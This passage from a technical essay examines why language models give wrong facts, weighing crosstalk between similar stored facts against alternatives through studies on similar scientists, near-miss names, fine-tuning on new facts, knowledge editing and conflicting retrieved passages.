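Even this baseline is probably too low. A model that recognises Tarvasy as Hungarian will guess Budapest rather than Vienna, and her nearest neighbours are Hungarian too. Among the Hungarians, Budapest accounts for 47 per cent of the guesses and of the neighbours' birthplaces. If Vienna has the same share among the Austrians, the expected match rate is $0.47^2$, or 22 per cent, and chance would produce 240 or more matches about one time in fifteen. The same data are therefore strong evidence of crosstalk or hardly any, depending on how much information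 about the subject the baseline assumes the model has.

A count also has to leave out neighbours who share the correct answer, since a wrong answer cannot match theirs. As in the toy table, a match does not show whether the model stored the right fact.

### Pairs of similar scientists

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models on similar entities and also checked what the models knew. They collected Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and used a separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to find pairs with very similar awards, fields and careers. The similarity therefore comes from the scientists' biographies, not from the tested models' own representations.

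For each pair, Gemini wrote a short biography that fits both people and added one fact that rules one of them out. A typical question describes a theoretical physicist who held the Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. The 2,925 questions left after filtering make up the ScientistQA test set.

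The researchers asked two yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, each in a separate conversation. In this example, the questions were whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. The table gives results for five of the eight configurations when the model saw only the two names and the description.

| Model | Errors on the pair question | Both facts right when asked separately | Errors when both facts were right | Errors when they were not | Share of errors with both facts right |
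|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 60% | 34.5% | 41% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76% | 19.0% | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86% | 2.6% | 29% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 86% | 7.9% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 97% | 2.0% | 19% | 78% |

Six of the eight configurations made no errors when the prompt included both full profiles, so the models can compare two people when given the facts.

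The last column is the main result, but it overstates how often a model failed to use a fact it knew. A model that knows neither fact still answers both yes-or-no questions correctly a quarter of the time by guessing at random. If Claude with low thinking either knew both facts or guessed at random, about 230 of the 2,233 questions where it got both facts right would be lucky guesses. Random guessing on the pair questions would then account for about 115 of the 424 errors in that group, leaving about 300 in which the model knew both facts and still picked the wrong person.

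ScientistQA is good evidence that a model can get a stored fact wrong when it has to choose between two similar people. It is much weaker evidence about what causes the error. The question offers only two scientists, so apart from two unusable replies, every wrong answer automatically names a similar person, and there is no baseline to compare this with. The wording of the question may also cause errors, since a model that overlooks the word "never" would choose Einstein without confusing him with anyone.

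Hu and colleagues explain the errors by frequency: an association that is common in the training text outweighs the rarer one the question asks for. They tested the simplest version, a preference for famous names. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61 per cent of all questions but in only 45 to 57 per cent of the errors, so fame does not attract wrong answers. This is only weak evidence against crosstalk, because a famous person's facts interfere more strongly but the model has also learned more that rules that person out. The researchers call their evidence behavioural, not mechanistic, and they did not measure how often the associations occur in training data.

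### Names one letter away from a famous one

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, defined neighbours by spelling and included proper controls. For 995 frequently looked-up public figures, they made names that differed by one edit, names that shared only the first name or surname, and entirely synthetic names. They excluded any control name that belonged to a notable person.

When shown each near-miss name by itself, Claude Sonnet 5.5 linked it to the famous person in 66 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95 per cent. For comparison, the models claimed to recognise a real person behind 5 to 20 per cent of the synthetic names. The answer form had a field for noting that a name resembles a well-known one, so the high figures show that the models can find the famous person when asked to look for a resemblance, but not that they mistake one person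 for the other.

Another experiment comes closer to answering that question. The models read a short text about a person who had, for example, joined a community choir, and were asked to label the person's occupation, age and country using only the text. The correct label was always that the text does not say. When the text used the famous name, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered occupation 17 per cent of the time. It supplied remembered facts in about 1 per cent of cases with the near-miss name, and never with a shared first name or surname. The other two models never supplied remembered facts under any name.

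The 1 per cent is probably a lower limit, since the instructions forbade the use of outside knowledge. But the exact name produced the effect under the same instructions, and changing one letter removed nearly all of it. In the linear memory from the earlier calculation, a key with a cosine of 0.9 to the famous one would retrieve 90 per cent of the signal. Either real models separate such keys much better, or they detect the misspelling and suppress the famous person's fact. The near-miss names also belong to nobody notable, so there was probably no stored fact about them for the famous person's fact to block.

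### Identifiers and citations

Names of people are short, and a wrong name usually matches a neighbour's value completely or not at all. Answers with several parts can match partially. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) studied identifiers in ontologies, catalogues of the concepts in a field. The Gene Ontology, for example, gives kidney development the number GO:0001822. The number can't be worked out from the label, so a model has to have stored it. GPT-4, the best of four older models, got 12.7 per cent of the Gene Ontology numbers right, and Pythia-12B got 0.7 per cent.

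The wrong numbers were on average 3.8 edits away from the right ones for GPT-4 and 4.4 for Pythia. This is nearly what chance would give, even though the numbers have seven digits. Most of the identifiers quoted in the paper begin with two zeros, and two unrelated identifiers of that form would differ in about 4.5 of the other five digits.

The labels are more informative. Bombieri and colleagues looked up which concept each wrong number belonged to, then divided the number of words its label shared with the right label by the number of distinct words in the two labels. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" score 0.5 on this measure. GPT-4's errors averaged 0.34 and Pythia's 0.15. The measure compares only the wording of the labels, and many labels share words such as "regulation" and "cell", but the researchers give no chance level. Pythia stored almost none of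 the numbers, so its average can serve as a rough floor, and GPT-4's is about 0.19 higher.

Among the 500 numbers each model repeated most, those from Pythia, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 belonged disproportionately to concepts common on the web, while GPT-4's did not. A habit of giving popular numbers is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-4's overlap. The best remaining explanations are crosstalk between concepts with similar labels and a loose association between words and ranges of numbers. About 8 per cent of GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology numbers belonged to no concept, so recalling a similar concept's number cannot by itself explain those errors.

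There is less evidence from citations. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* collected 100 references that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory, of which 15 were fully correct, 68 partly wrong and 17 entirely invented. The evidence that the model merges similar papers comes mainly from one of these references. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in the journal *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. The model cited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" as a 2023 article in that journal.

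The main title and the journal look like pieces of two real records. Since the 2020 paper has 19,612 citations, the model had very probably stored much of both. But the wrong year can be explained without a similar record. The prompt asked for recent papers and contained a template with 2023 as the sample year, and all four error cases that Junichiro Niimi's paper describes in detail have that date. The volume number, 66, also matches the journal's numbering for 2023, so the model seems to have chosen the volume to fit the year it guessed. Niimi likewise attributes wrong years to a general sense of when a field was active.

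The similarity here is in the titles and author lists, and there is no baseline. The comparison badly needs one because, with thousands of papers on a topic, a determined reader can find a source for almost any fragment of an invented title.

### Other routes to a neighbour's answer

Even if a model's wrong answers match a similar entity's value clearly more often than in a good baseline, that would not prove crosstalk between stored facts, because at least three other processes can produce such matches.

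The model may misread the name. If the early layers represent "Tarvasy" as the chemist, the lookup works correctly but returns a fact about the wrong person. The layer-by-layer results for "Georgia" show that telling entities apart takes several layers, so the process could fail along the way. A misread name should affect every question about the physicist, so the model would also give her the chemist's profession and university, whereas crosstalk at the lookup can damage one weakly stored fact and leave the others intact.

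The training text may contain the confusion. Journalists and web pages mix up people with similar names, and a model that learned "the physicist Ilona Tarvasy, born in Debrecen" from such a page has accurately stored a false statement. Models trained on the same web pages would then tend to share the error. In ScientistQA, 1,489 questions were missed by at least one of the eight configurations. The number would be about 2,050 if their errors were independent and 1,089 if they overlapped as much as possible. The errors therefore overlap a good deal, though only ten questions were missed by all eight. The overlap could come from shared training text or from some questions being harder.

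The model may also compose the answer from general features. In *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3 8B answered French when asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, but Japanese when an irrelevant sentence about the Honda Civic came before the question. The researchers propose that the model identifies the class of answer the question needs, here a language, and combines it with a feature from the prompt, here Japan.

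Their evidence covers 39 relations. The added sentences changed 38 per cent of Llama's answers, though accuracy fell only from 47 to 43 per cent. The researchers then annotated 500 answers that had newly entered the model's top three. Of these, 82 per cent contained a recognisable feature of the added sentence, 84 per cent belonged to the right class and 71 per cent did both. If the two properties were unrelated, they would coincide 69 per cent of the time, so the 71 per cent figure adds little to the other two. A statistical test is more convincing, because a given sentence went with the same answer across 100 different questions far more often than expected by chance. An intervention is also more convincing. When Cheng and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the added sentence in two layers, the model switched to an answer that the question itself suggested in 465 of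 1,000 cases.

In these experiments the misleading feature came from a sentence added to the prompt. A closed-book question has no such sentence, but the name in it can also supply features. If "Tarvasy" sounds eastern Hungarian, the model can combine that feature with the class "city" and answer Debrecen. The answer then matches the chemist's birthplace even though the model didn't use the fact about her. This is the second baseline in the invented example, with a finer feature than nationality. It is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out because similar people have similar features.

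### A design that would tell them apart

The experiment needs an open model with searchable training text, and some subjects whose facts the model has stored and others whose facts it has not. Whether the model can complete the original page is a reasonable test of storage. Before asking any questions, researchers would choose two other people for each subject. The first is the nearest neighbour, whose key is closest to the subject's at the layer where the lookup happens. The second is a decoy, whose key is far from the subject's but who matches the neighbour in nationality, profession, fame and the popularity of her answer. The table gives the predictions for an error that names Debrecen.

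| Measurement | Crosstalk from the chemist's fact | Name misread as the chemist's | False statement in training text | Answer composed from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with the neighbour, compared with the decoy | More | More | More | About equal |
| The physicist's other attributes | Mostly her own | The chemist's | Mostly her own | Her own or typical ones |
| "Tarvasy, born in Debrecen" in the training text | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
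| Invented names with the same features but distant keys | Other cities | Other cities | Other cities | Often Debrecen |
| Answer after removing the chemist's birthplace | Szeged, if stored | Changes, but not to Szeged | Still Debrecen | Still Debrecen |

Only the last row shows whether the chemist's fact blocked a stored one, and it takes the most work to test. The count can show where that work is worthwhile. With the same invented match rate of 24 per cent and a carelessly chosen decoy that matches 15 per cent of the errors, about 300 errors would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an excess at the usual 5 per cent threshold. This would take about 7,000 errors with a carefully chosen decoy that matches 22 per cent.

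## Changing what is stored: model size, frequency and newly taught facts

Teaching a model new facts and checking what happens to the old ones is much easier than finding the chemist's fact in a finished model and removing it. It also tests the most distinctive prediction of crosstalk. A fact should become harder to recall when the model learns other facts with overlapping keys, even though the training on that fact has not changed.

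In the earlier toy memory, Debrecen usually outscored Szeged when the chemist's fact was 1.2 times as strong as the physicist's and their keys had an overlap of 0.9. If the memory learned the chemist's fact second, the physicist's fact would still give Szeged its full score of 1, and removing the chemist's fact would make Szeged the top answer again.

Training a real network on a new fact adds a term to the sum, but it also changes weights that old facts use. Learning about the chemist might shrink the physicist's own contribution from 1 to 0.1, and removing the chemist's contribution would then not restore the correct answer. New errors after new facts are a sign of some kind of interference, but only recovery of the correct answer shows that the old fact is still stored.

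### Larger models and better-covered topics

Smith and colleagues looked for the effects of interference without adding anything to a model. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the 8,913 references that came back. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how well a reference matches a real publication with how relevant it is to the topic. For 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the best fit was

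$$\text{quality} = \sigma\big(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19\big).$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, from 1 to 405, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. The researchers used $S$ as a proxy for how often the training text covers the topic, which they could not check.

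For a model with 70 billion parameters, the first term is 2.73. Climate change, with 1.2 million works, adds 2.80, so the formula's total is 0.34 and the quality is 0.58. School dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works, adds only 0.69, and the quality falls to 0.15. By this formula, a model would need about 1.8 trillion parameters to do as well on the rural topic as the 70-billion model does on climate change.

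The two variables explain 60 per cent of the variance, and model size alone explains 42 per cent. Much also depends on other factors, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23. Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify, the service that checked the references, and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors compared the service's ratings with human judgement, and the two agreed on 94 per cent of 301 ratings. In every disagreement the service had failed to confirm a real reference, so it probably did not make the models look better than they were.

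Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with their superposition account, in which more exposure strengthens a fact's signal and a larger model has less background interference. If we rank a topic's facts from the most common to the rarest, the model recalls them down to some cut-off, which moves further down the list as $P$ or $S$ increases. But a model that stored the common facts and dropped the rest would also have a cut-off, and the capacity calculation for small memories shows that this is the best policy when space is short. The fit therefore locates the cut-off but can't show whether the facts below it are missing or are stored but obscured by interference.

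The researchers partly concede this. They say the data are consistent with their formula but do not single it out, and that only controlled pretraining could establish that frequency is a cause. They also note that $S$ mixes two effects, because a topic with more works has more facts to store and repeats each one more often. This matters for crosstalk, since a topic with more facts should contain more close neighbours. The positive coefficient shows only that any harm from the extra neighbours is smaller than the benefit of extra exposure. The formula has no separate term for the number of competing facts, so it does not test the sharp prediction.

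The errors look like a mixture. Llama 3.2 1B, at the bottom of the scale, gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. This looks like guessing from a template. Somewhat better models often cite a real paper but get some of its details wrong, so they must have stored at least part of the record. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models often fail to recall rare facts they encode, which suggests that low frequency affects access as well as storage.

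### Learning to guess, or losing facts to neighbours

Controlled experiments usually add facts by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Researchers agree that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not know makes it get more of its old facts wrong, but they disagree about why.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, started from PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question 170 times, under ten different prompts, and called a fact unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm as long as training stopped early. As training went on, accuracy on test questions followed a straight line:

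$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U ,$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned to answer, as shares of the training set. The test questions did not appear in the training set, so the model had to rely on what it already knew.

The harm also spread to seven relations absent from the training set, though the coefficient for unknown facts shrank from −8.3 to −3.0. For example, learning where places are located could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns the behaviour of giving answers that have no basis in what it knows. They also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model then chose to answer stayed at 61.8 per cent however long they trained it. Without the replacement, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8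 per cent with longer training.

That test is less decisive than it looks, because replacing the answers removes both the incentive to guess and the new facts that the old ones could overlap with. The model also answered fewer questions as training continued. Its share of correct answers over all questions, including those it did not answer, fell from 36.3 to 34.4 per cent, so the replacement roughly halved the loss.

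A habit of guessing explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it does not obviously explain why a model would start getting facts wrong that it used to get right every time. Among the facts that PaLM 2-S had answered correctly under all ten prompts, the fine-tuned model got 98.4 per cent right after long training on similarly well-known facts, but 55.8 per cent after equally long training on unknown ones.

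Kaplan and colleagues tested whether guessing, interference or a lack of capacity makes a model forget old facts as it learns new ones. They first reproduced the forgetting in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Recall of old facts peaked at 93 per cent and fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new ones, but stayed stable without the new facts. When training could change only the attention layers, the model learned about 1 per cent of the new facts and kept 93 per cent of the old ones.

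They then taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country, and varied only the names. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, like Bergadena, and others were random identifiers. Two intermediate kinds were recombined names with one or two pieces swapped for pieces of an identifier. The table gives the results for 10,000 new places of each kind.

| Names of the new places | Average cosine with real cities before training | Points of recall lost on real places |
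|---|---|---|
| Recombined from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |

With a million new places, recombined names lowered the score by 39 points and random identifiers by at most 4. The model learned the new facts perfectly in every condition, so differences in learning them do not explain the gap. The model is also unlikely to have run out of room. Even with 200 possible countries, a million random facts carry less than 8 million bits of information, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters.

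The result is strong evidence that overlap matters, but it does not fully rule out guessing. A model could learn to name an arbitrary country for anything that sounds like a town, which a random identifier doesn't. This learned guessing would be limited to one type of question, and it would probably also fade gradually as the names became less town-like. The wrong answers could distinguish the two explanations. If the model now places Milan in the country of the invented towns most similar to it, their facts are interfering. If it places Milan in whichever countries were most common among all the new facts, it has learned a guessing pattern.

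### How much overlap counts

Kaplan and colleagues also derive how likely the model is to forget an old fact. If $m$ is the fact's margin before the new training, $\eta$ the learning rate, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\rho_j$ the overlap of the old key with the $j$th new one, the probability falls as the following ratio rises:

$$\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{R/d}}, \qquad R = \sum_j \rho_j^2 .$$

Newly taught facts interfere more with stored facts when there are more of them or when their keys are closer to the stored facts' keys. Stored facts whose correct answer has only a small margin over the alternatives are the first to be recalled wrongly.

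The measured cosines do not fit this formula if used directly. A million identifiers with a cosine of 0.45 give an $R$ of at least 200,000, while ten thousand recombined names cannot give more than 10,000, even if they all had the same key as the old fact. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. For the formula to hold, the relevant overlap must be less than a tenth as large for identifiers as for names. Most of the 0.45 is probably the component that all vectors in the layer share. Kaplan and colleagues present the derivation as a qualitative way to predict the order of conditions, but when the number of facts differs between conditions, even the order depends on leaving that component out.

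The evidence on small margins is mixed. After fine-tuning on new facts, the 1.5-billion model lost some of the facts it would have got right after training on known facts alone. As predicted, it lost fewer of those it knew firmly (about 16 per cent) than of those it knew only under some prompts (about 28 per cent). In the same comparison, PaLM 2-S, trained on unknown facts only, lost 43 per cent of the firmly known facts and 38 per cent of the others.

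### The name and the wording

A third explanation concerns attention. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about two thirds of these people, to control which facts it knew, and then fine-tuned it on questions about known and unknown people. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for people the model already knew fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes, and on real facts, fell less. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it produced the answer.

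If the loss of attention causes the errors, a model asked where Tarvasy was born gives more weight to "born" and less to "Tarvasy", and so becomes more likely to give any answer that fits the rest of the question. This can happen without interference from a particular rival fact.

Dang and colleagues tested this by penalising changes in what the attention layers produce. Errors became rarer, both on the affected attribute and on real facts. On the real facts, however, attention to the name fell even further than without the penalty, so the amount of attention cannot be the whole explanation. (The penalty also reduced attention in a model trained only on known facts, which makes the comparison harder to read.)

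To find out what makes the damage spread, they also trained the model on unknown people in one reasoning task and tested it on variants that changed the wording, the meaning or both.

| Test task compared with the training task | Shared tokens | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | 100% | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6 |
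| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9 |

Wording matters far more than meaning here, while in the experiment with invented places the name mattered. The two results need not conflict, because Kaplan and colleagues kept the question the same and varied the names, while Dang and colleagues drew all their names from the same lists and varied the question. If a key is roughly the sum of a subject part and a relation part, each study changed one part and held the other fixed, and both found more damage where the new keys lay closer to the old ones. The damage to unrelated relations in PaLM 2-S was about a third as large, which would also fit, since those questions share a format with the training questions but not a relation. This reading is an inference across three studies that measure similarity differently, and it doesn't show whether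 the damage passes through attention or the lookup.

The most telling evidence about storage comes from changing the order of training. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unknown people first and on known people for the last 20 per cent of the data. It did nearly as well as a model trained only on known people, and much better than one trained on the same examples in shuffled order. The final stretch contained none of the test facts, and accuracy recovered even on attributes it left out. Many of the old facts must therefore still have been in the weights while the model was getting them wrong.

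### Forgetting that reverses itself

Old facts can also come back without any reminder. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on invented biographies and split the possible answers to each question in half. People in set A had answers from one half, and people in set B from the other. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed early, partly recovered while the model went on learning the same new people, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly, without the early collapse. Researchers call this kind of recoverable loss spurious forgetting.

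To explain it, Palit and colleagues built a small associative memory in which every key has a common part and a part of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i .$$

The direction $\mu$ is the same for all facts, $e_i$ is random, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. A training step on a new fact changes the output for every key in proportion to that key's overlap with the new fact's key. The random parts barely overlap, so the overlap is about $\alpha$ for all old facts, and training on new facts shifts all their outputs in the same direction.

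Suppose a model has stored the birthplaces of thousands of Hungarians, and we then teach it the birthplaces of thousands of new people, all from Austria. In this invented example, one of the Hungarians is Tarvasy, for whom the correct answer, Szeged, scores 1 at first and Vienna scores 0.3. The new facts then add 0.9 to the score of every Austrian city, whoever the question is about, and Vienna wins with 1.2. Szeged still scores higher than every other Hungarian city, and subtracting the 0.9 from the Austrian cities would make it the top answer again. From its answers alone, the model would seem to lack Tarvasy's birthplace, though it is still stored.

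The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in the network that rescales each vector to a fixed length. If the common shift has size $s$ and the part specific to each fact has size $r$, then, up to a positive factor, the shift grows at the rate

$$r\,\gamma_{\text{common}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{own}} .$$

The two $\gamma$s measure how strongly the common direction and the specific parts push the model towards the right answers to the new questions. Early on, the specific parts push it towards wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new people individually, $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ turns positive. A large shift then reduces the contribution of the specific parts after rescaling, so training shrinks the shift. As a side effect, the model recovers the old facts, which never happened in the small memory without normalisation.

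In the small transformer, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in scores over all of A's facts about the same attribute and subtracted that average. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. They ran a similar experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Since they could not design the old facts there, they used facts the model already knew and taught it new ones whose answers began with different tokens. When the new facts were about invented people, the old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, the old facts did not recover at all. Palit and colleagues' explanation is that the kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the common direction stays useful and training never removes it. But the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the study covers only one pretrained model.

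They then removed from each weight matrix in that model the direction that dominated its change during fine-tuning. With both kinds of new subject, this restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Removing the dominant direction also lowered recall of the new facts, but the edited model still recalled more old facts than the original run had at the same level of new learning.

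This experiment comes closest so far to the deletion test for facts that the model learned in training. Adding facts made the model lose old answers, and removing a contribution shared by thousands of the new facts brought those answers back. Because the contribution is shared, no single rival fact caused the loss. The damage also came from recent training, so it may not resemble the interference behind an error that a model has made since pretraining.

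The common shift may also explain part of the damage to unrelated relations in PaLM 2-S. If every new answer is a place or a spouse, fine-tuning could push the model towards such answers even when the question asks for a founder. In the experiment of Kaplan and colleagues, the model got worse at recalling facts about real places after it learned about invented ones. This needs another explanation, because the old and new answers were all countries. It is closer to the slow decline, in which each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts whose keys overlap most with its own, according to Palit and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues allow that such facts may still be stored but hard to recall.

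### Changing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing changes a single fact by calculating a new weight matrix directly, without further training. The usual formula adds a small matrix that gives the edited key the desired output. Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens to the other facts after $n$ such edits. The output for an old fact with key $k_j$ changes by

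$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i , \qquad p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_i} ,$$

where $k_i$ is the key of the $i$th edit, $\delta_i$ is the correction that it makes, and $C$ records how the model's keys are spread out. Each edit leaks a share $p$ of its correction into the old fact. The leak is zero only if the two keys are at right angles after whitening, a rescaling that stops the directions common to many keys from dominating. That is the kind of correction the raw cosines above seemed to need.

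Hu and colleagues measured $p$ for 128 subjects in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and GPT-J models. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of large ones. The values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models, which supports Smith and colleagues' assumption that interference falls as models grow. Hu and colleagues conclude that overlap is the fundamental reason models break down after dozens or hundreds of edits, because the leaks accumulate in proportion to the number of edits. However, the values of $p$ average about zero, so leaks from unrelated edits should partly cancel. A hundred edits should then do about ten times the damage of one, unless the corrections push in the same direction.

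Some pairs kept a large overlap at every model size. In the first layer of all three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a $p$ above 0.95. Editing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer made the model give French for Bukovsky too. The researchers suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning. A simpler explanation is that the names are spelled alike, since such methods usually read the key at the last token of the name, and in the first layer that vector reflects little besides spelling. The names in the researchers' other example, Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, also end in the same characters.

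Researchers could easily test the Tarvasy case by changing the chemist's birthplace from Debrecen to Pécs and asking about the physicist again. If the answer also changed to Pécs, it was coming from the chemist's fact, though this would not show whether the model had ever stored Szeged. To find that out, they would have to delete the chemist's birthplace without replacing it, and the result would depend on how they did so. In the toy memory with an overlap of 0.9, the chemist's key retrieves Debrecen with a score of 1.2 and, by leakage from the physicist, Szeged with a score of 0.9. Blanking the chemist's whole output would also cut the physicist's score for Szeged from 1 to 0.19, and a general pattern could then make Budapest the answer. Removing only Debrecen would leave the physicist's score for Szeged at 1, so the answer would be Szeged.

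## What supplying a document shows

Retrieval augmentation, which adds documents to the prompt, is the usual remedy for factual errors. Suppose a model answers that Ilona Tarvasy was born in Debrecen, then changes its answer to Szeged when given a page that lists Szeged as the birthplace. The model could have copied the city from the page whether or not its weights contained the fact, so the new answer doesn't show that the fact was missing.

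In the earlier toy table, Szeged scores 0.1 or 0.2 points below the winning city if the model has stored the physicist's birthplace, and 0.5 or 0.6 below if it has not. A passage that adds 1 point to Szeged's score corrects all four errors, so we can't tell from the correction what caused them.

### Four passages that can separate the causes

We learn more from supplying a document when it contradicts the model, omits the answer or describes someone else, or when the model answers wrongly even though the document states the answer.

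| Passage in the prompt | Stored, but the chemist's fact interferes | Not stored | Stored, no interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a false birthplace where the model otherwise gives the right one | The model accepts Debrecen more readily than Pécs | No fact to contradict | It accepts both about equally readily |
| Describes the physicist, omits her birthplace | Szeged returns, mostly when the details set her apart from the chemist | Szeged appears only as often as the details give it away | Szeged may return with any details about her |
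| Describes the chemist, omits her birthplace | Debrecen becomes more likely | Debrecen becomes more likely if the guess came from the chemist's fact | Little change |
| States the right birthplace | Few errors survive, and those repeat Debrecen | More errors survive | Few errors survive |

The prediction for contradictions follows from the toy memory. Suppose the model normally answers correctly about the physicist, scoring Szeged at 1 and Debrecen at 0.9 because the chemist's key overlaps with hers. If a false passage adds 0.5 to the city it names, a passage naming Debrecen raises it to 1.4, above Szeged. A passage naming Pécs raises it from near zero to only about 0.5, so the model still answers Szeged. Budapest would also start with a higher score in a model that tends to name the capital, so the comparison city should be about as common as Debrecen.

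A passage that omits the answer acts on the key. In the earlier calculation for the original page, a key combined a part for the subject with a part for the surrounding text. Let $\tau$ be the overlap between the new passage and the text around the physicist's fact, and $\tau'$ its overlap with the text around the chemist's. If the two names overlap by $c$ and the memory holds the chemist's fact $r$ times as strongly, Szeged beats Debrecen when

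$$1 + \tau > r\,(c + \tau').$$

Take $c = 0.9$ and $r = 1.2$ again. A passage about her work in physics, with $\tau = 0.3$ and $\tau' = 0.1$, gives 1.3 for Szeged and 1.2 for Debrecen, so the model answers Szeged. A passage about Hungarian science in general, with $\tau = \tau' = 0.2$, gives 1.2 for Szeged and 1.32 for Debrecen, so the model still answers Debrecen. Comparing the two passages would therefore test for this particular neighbour, which a single passage can't do.

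### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

Researchers have studied contradictions far more than the other cases. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave false statements to 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. They paired 218 countries with one another's capitals, which gave 47,299 prompts, and added five other relations, such as who wrote a given book.

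Larger models tended to give the true answer more often, but the wording of the question mattered much more. Qwen3-14B never preferred the real capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but preferred it 95 per cent of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Later training had no consistent effect. It raised the share of true answers by 21 points on average in one version of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3.

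A model may accept a false statement because it has no stored answer that conflicts with it, so Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for the facts without the false statement. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 per cent or more of the capitals and official languages, so for most of these facts the false statement did compete with a stored answer. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors. The researchers conclude that these models had not stored the authors, and that accepting a false statement about a book's author is therefore not a sign that the prompt overrode a stored answer.

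This check is necessary but coarse. It gives an average for each model and relation, so it can't show whether the model knew the particular fact that the prompt contradicted. Zero recall under one wording also doesn't prove that a fact is missing, as the experiments with cues showed. The researchers report that the small models gave the right answer a higher probability than a random wrong one at least half of the time. They take this to mean that the models favour the right answer, but a random choice would also favour it half of the time.

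An older experiment did check each fact. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) kept 10,000 statements that GPT-2 small completes correctly, such as "iPhone was developed by Apple". After the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", the false answer outscored the true one in 96 per cent of cases. The true answer's score still rose through the layers, so the prompt had not erased the fact. The figure would probably be lower with an ordinary document, because the word "Redefine" encourages the model to accept the new claim.

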